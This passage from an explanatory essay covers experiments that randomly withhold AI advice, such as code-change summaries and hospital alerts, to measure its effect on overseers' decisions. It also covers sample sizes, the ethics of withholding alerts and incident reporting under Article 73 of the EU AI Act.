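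The files for this test should include only facts from before the summary appeared or was due to appear, since the summary can affect later facts. This rule excludes some of the best evidence about a single case, such as a mistake copied from the summary. The assessors could rate each case first from the restricted file and then again from the full file.

The random draw provides only a rough check on the ratings from full files. In this example, the summary caused at least about 100 of the 200 switches. If the assessors attribute only 40 switches to it, they have missed about 60 or more. If they attribute 170, they may have overcounted. But they could also be right, because the summary may have caused more than 100 switches while dissuading other overseers who would have switched on a second look without it.

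### How many decisions it takes

The number of decisions needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in approvals from 20% without the summary to 25% with it. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With equal groups, the standard formula is

decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

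where p₀ and p₁ are the two approval rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

A company that reviews 200 changes a week could collect the 2,180 decisions in about 11 weeks. It would need about 4,200 decisions per group to detect a rise half as large, from 20% to 22.5%.

Hiding the summary less often means fewer decisions go without it, but the experiment takes longer. In the four-way design, the main comparison would need about 590 decisions with the summary hidden and 4,100 with it shown. Collecting them would take about 29 weeks, because the software hides the summary without requesting a first judgment in only 10% of changes.

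These figures assume that the software draws a number for every change. If it instead assigned each engineer to work with or without summaries, the company would need more decisions, because one engineer's decisions tend to resemble each other. With 50 decisions per engineer, even a correlation of 0.02 between them would roughly double the number:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

Testing the assessors takes much longer. If a fifth of all changes start with "block" and have a favorable summary, a group that receives 10% of changes will need 50,000 changes to collect 1,000 such cases. At 200 changes a week, that would take almost five years. Only a very large company, or several companies pooling their cases, could do this without requesting first judgments far more often.

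Random withholding is impractical for rare decisions. If a company decides 12 times a year whether to shut down its payment system in an emergency, collecting 2,180 such decisions would take about 180 years, so it has to rely on case review. It can test its assessors' skill with experiments on routine changes, but overseers may treat advice differently when the stakes are high. The measured effect and the assessors' skill may therefore not carry over to emergency decisions.

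### Hospitals that have hidden AI alerts

Some hospitals have also withheld AI output at random in live work, on a larger scale than the Wisconsin court. Liang (2025) describes SmartAlert, a tool in the electronic health record that predicts when a repeat blood test is unlikely to reveal anything new. Its randomized pilot covered 9,270 admissions. This is close to what the company would measure, because SmartAlert is meant to change one decision, whether to repeat the test.

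Other trials measure patients' health, so they provide less evidence about decisions. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) assigned 10,422 hospital visits either to usual care or to a display of the patient's changing risk. Staff did not have to respond to the display. The main outcome was how long patients went without a serious decline, which could stay the same even if a display changed many decisions.

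In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, an AI system analyzed heart tracings and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. The cardiologist Eric Topol writes in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* that deaths from any cause within 90 days were 17% lower when physicians received the alerts. Alerts can save patients only if someone acts on them, so they must have changed some decisions, but we can't tell which ones from the death rates.

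### Withholding advice that would have helped

The heart-tracing trial also shows that withholding alerts can harm patients. Patients whose physicians did not get the alerts were about 20% more likely to die than those whose physicians did (1/0.83 ≈ 1.20). Nobody knew before the trial that the alerts would help, and finding out required a comparison group. Now that the benefit is known, a hospital could hardly justify withholding the same alerts at random just to learn how they influence physicians.

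Random withholding is therefore easiest to defend when people don't know whether the output helps and have agreed in advance what result would end the experiment. Angioni and Di Bello's probes mostly avoid this problem because they only delay the output. A clinic that followed their rule against depriving patients of needed support could hide output only where nobody needed it.

A safety net can reduce the risk. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 hospital patients in which, for some units, the software created alerts but did not send them. Patients in those units still received help from a rapid response team if they met standard criteria for deterioration. The study was not randomized, but a randomized one could use the same safety net.

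In code review, a second engineer could read the hidden summary after the overseer has decided but before the change goes live. The overseer's decision would still be unaided, and a serious warning would still reach someone in time. The company could also exempt some changes from the experiment, such as those where the summary warns of data loss, but it would have to do so before the random draw. If it removed alarming cases only after the software had hidden their summaries, the cases left in that group would be safer than those in the other groups.

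### What recording does to overseers

Angioni and Di Bello acknowledge that their probe might alter clinicians' judgment, slow them down, or become a routine they complete without thinking. The four-way design can measure the effect on judgment. If overseers who see the summary approve 70% of changes without being asked for a first judgment and 66% when they must record one, the request lowered approvals by 4 percentage points.

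The company can also check for thoughtless answers. On average, overseers' first judgments should match the decisions they make when the summary is hidden and nobody asks for a first judgment. If 75% of first judgments are "approve" but overseers approve only 60% of the changes in that comparison group, the first judgments are a poor guide to what overseers would decide unaided. Overseers may be typing "approve" just to get to the summary.

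Assessors do most of the extra work. With 200 changes a week, the software requests 40 first judgments, which take the whole team 40 minutes in total if each takes a minute. If two assessors each review 15 cases at 20 minutes per case, they need 10 hours in total. A company short of time should review fewer cases, chosen at random, and keep the probes. Angioni and Di Bello would monitor uncertain, high-impact decisions more intensively than administrative ones.

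Managers could also use the records to punish people. If an overseer records "block", reads the summary and then approves a change that causes an outage, the log makes the overseer look worse than it would without the first judgment. Angioni and Di Bello insist that monitoring should serve learning, not discipline. Punishment would also spoil the data, because overseers who fear it can protect themselves by recording vague first judgments or refusing to change their minds.

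The company could store first judgments under code numbers, give managers only totals and ban the judgments from performance reviews. But it can't promise complete secrecy, because under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office may copy records and question staff when it inspects companies under its supervision. Some overseers may want their records disclosed, since a first judgment could be the only proof that they had doubts before the assistant reassured them.

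### Who needs an answer about one decision

Average effects are enough for a company deciding whether to keep its assistant, but a patient seeking compensation, a court hearing the claim, and an overseer facing blame for an approval all need a judgment about the individual case. In the European Union, some AI developers will also have to make such judgments because the law requires them to report serious incidents.

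The Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

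The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines causation much as WHO does. An incident or malfunction causes harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The guidance explicitly includes harm that results from a human decision. In one example, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system analyzed a scan incorrectly. In another, the AI wrongly rates a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. Someone applying the test to these examples has to judge what the doctor would have done without the AI.

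The draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected user errors, so a provider could blame the overseer. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and drops in accuracy, so a correct answer that led a clinician to stop checking would be harder to count as either.

Nobody can set up and finish a trial in 15 days. An organization that already runs one would have approval rates and might have logged the overseer's first judgment. But the provider must report the incident, while the organization that employs the overseer will often hold these records, so the two would need to agree in advance on how to share them. Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, which could include disabling parts of it for an ablation study.

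These duties are only partly in effect. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendments that took effect a few days earlier did not change its wording. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations not specifically amended keep their original dates. However, the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

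Even after those dates, the Act will generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Summarizing ordinary code changes is not among the typical high-risk uses, so the company in the software case would probably not have to file a report. The Commission had not published the final guidance by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

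For AI medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and leaves injuries to the EU's medical device rules. The European Commission notes in its draft that, under those rules, incidents include inadequate information from the manufacturer and errors in use caused by a device's ergonomic features. So if a radiologist misreads a scan because the software displays a correct result in a confusing way, that could count as an incident.
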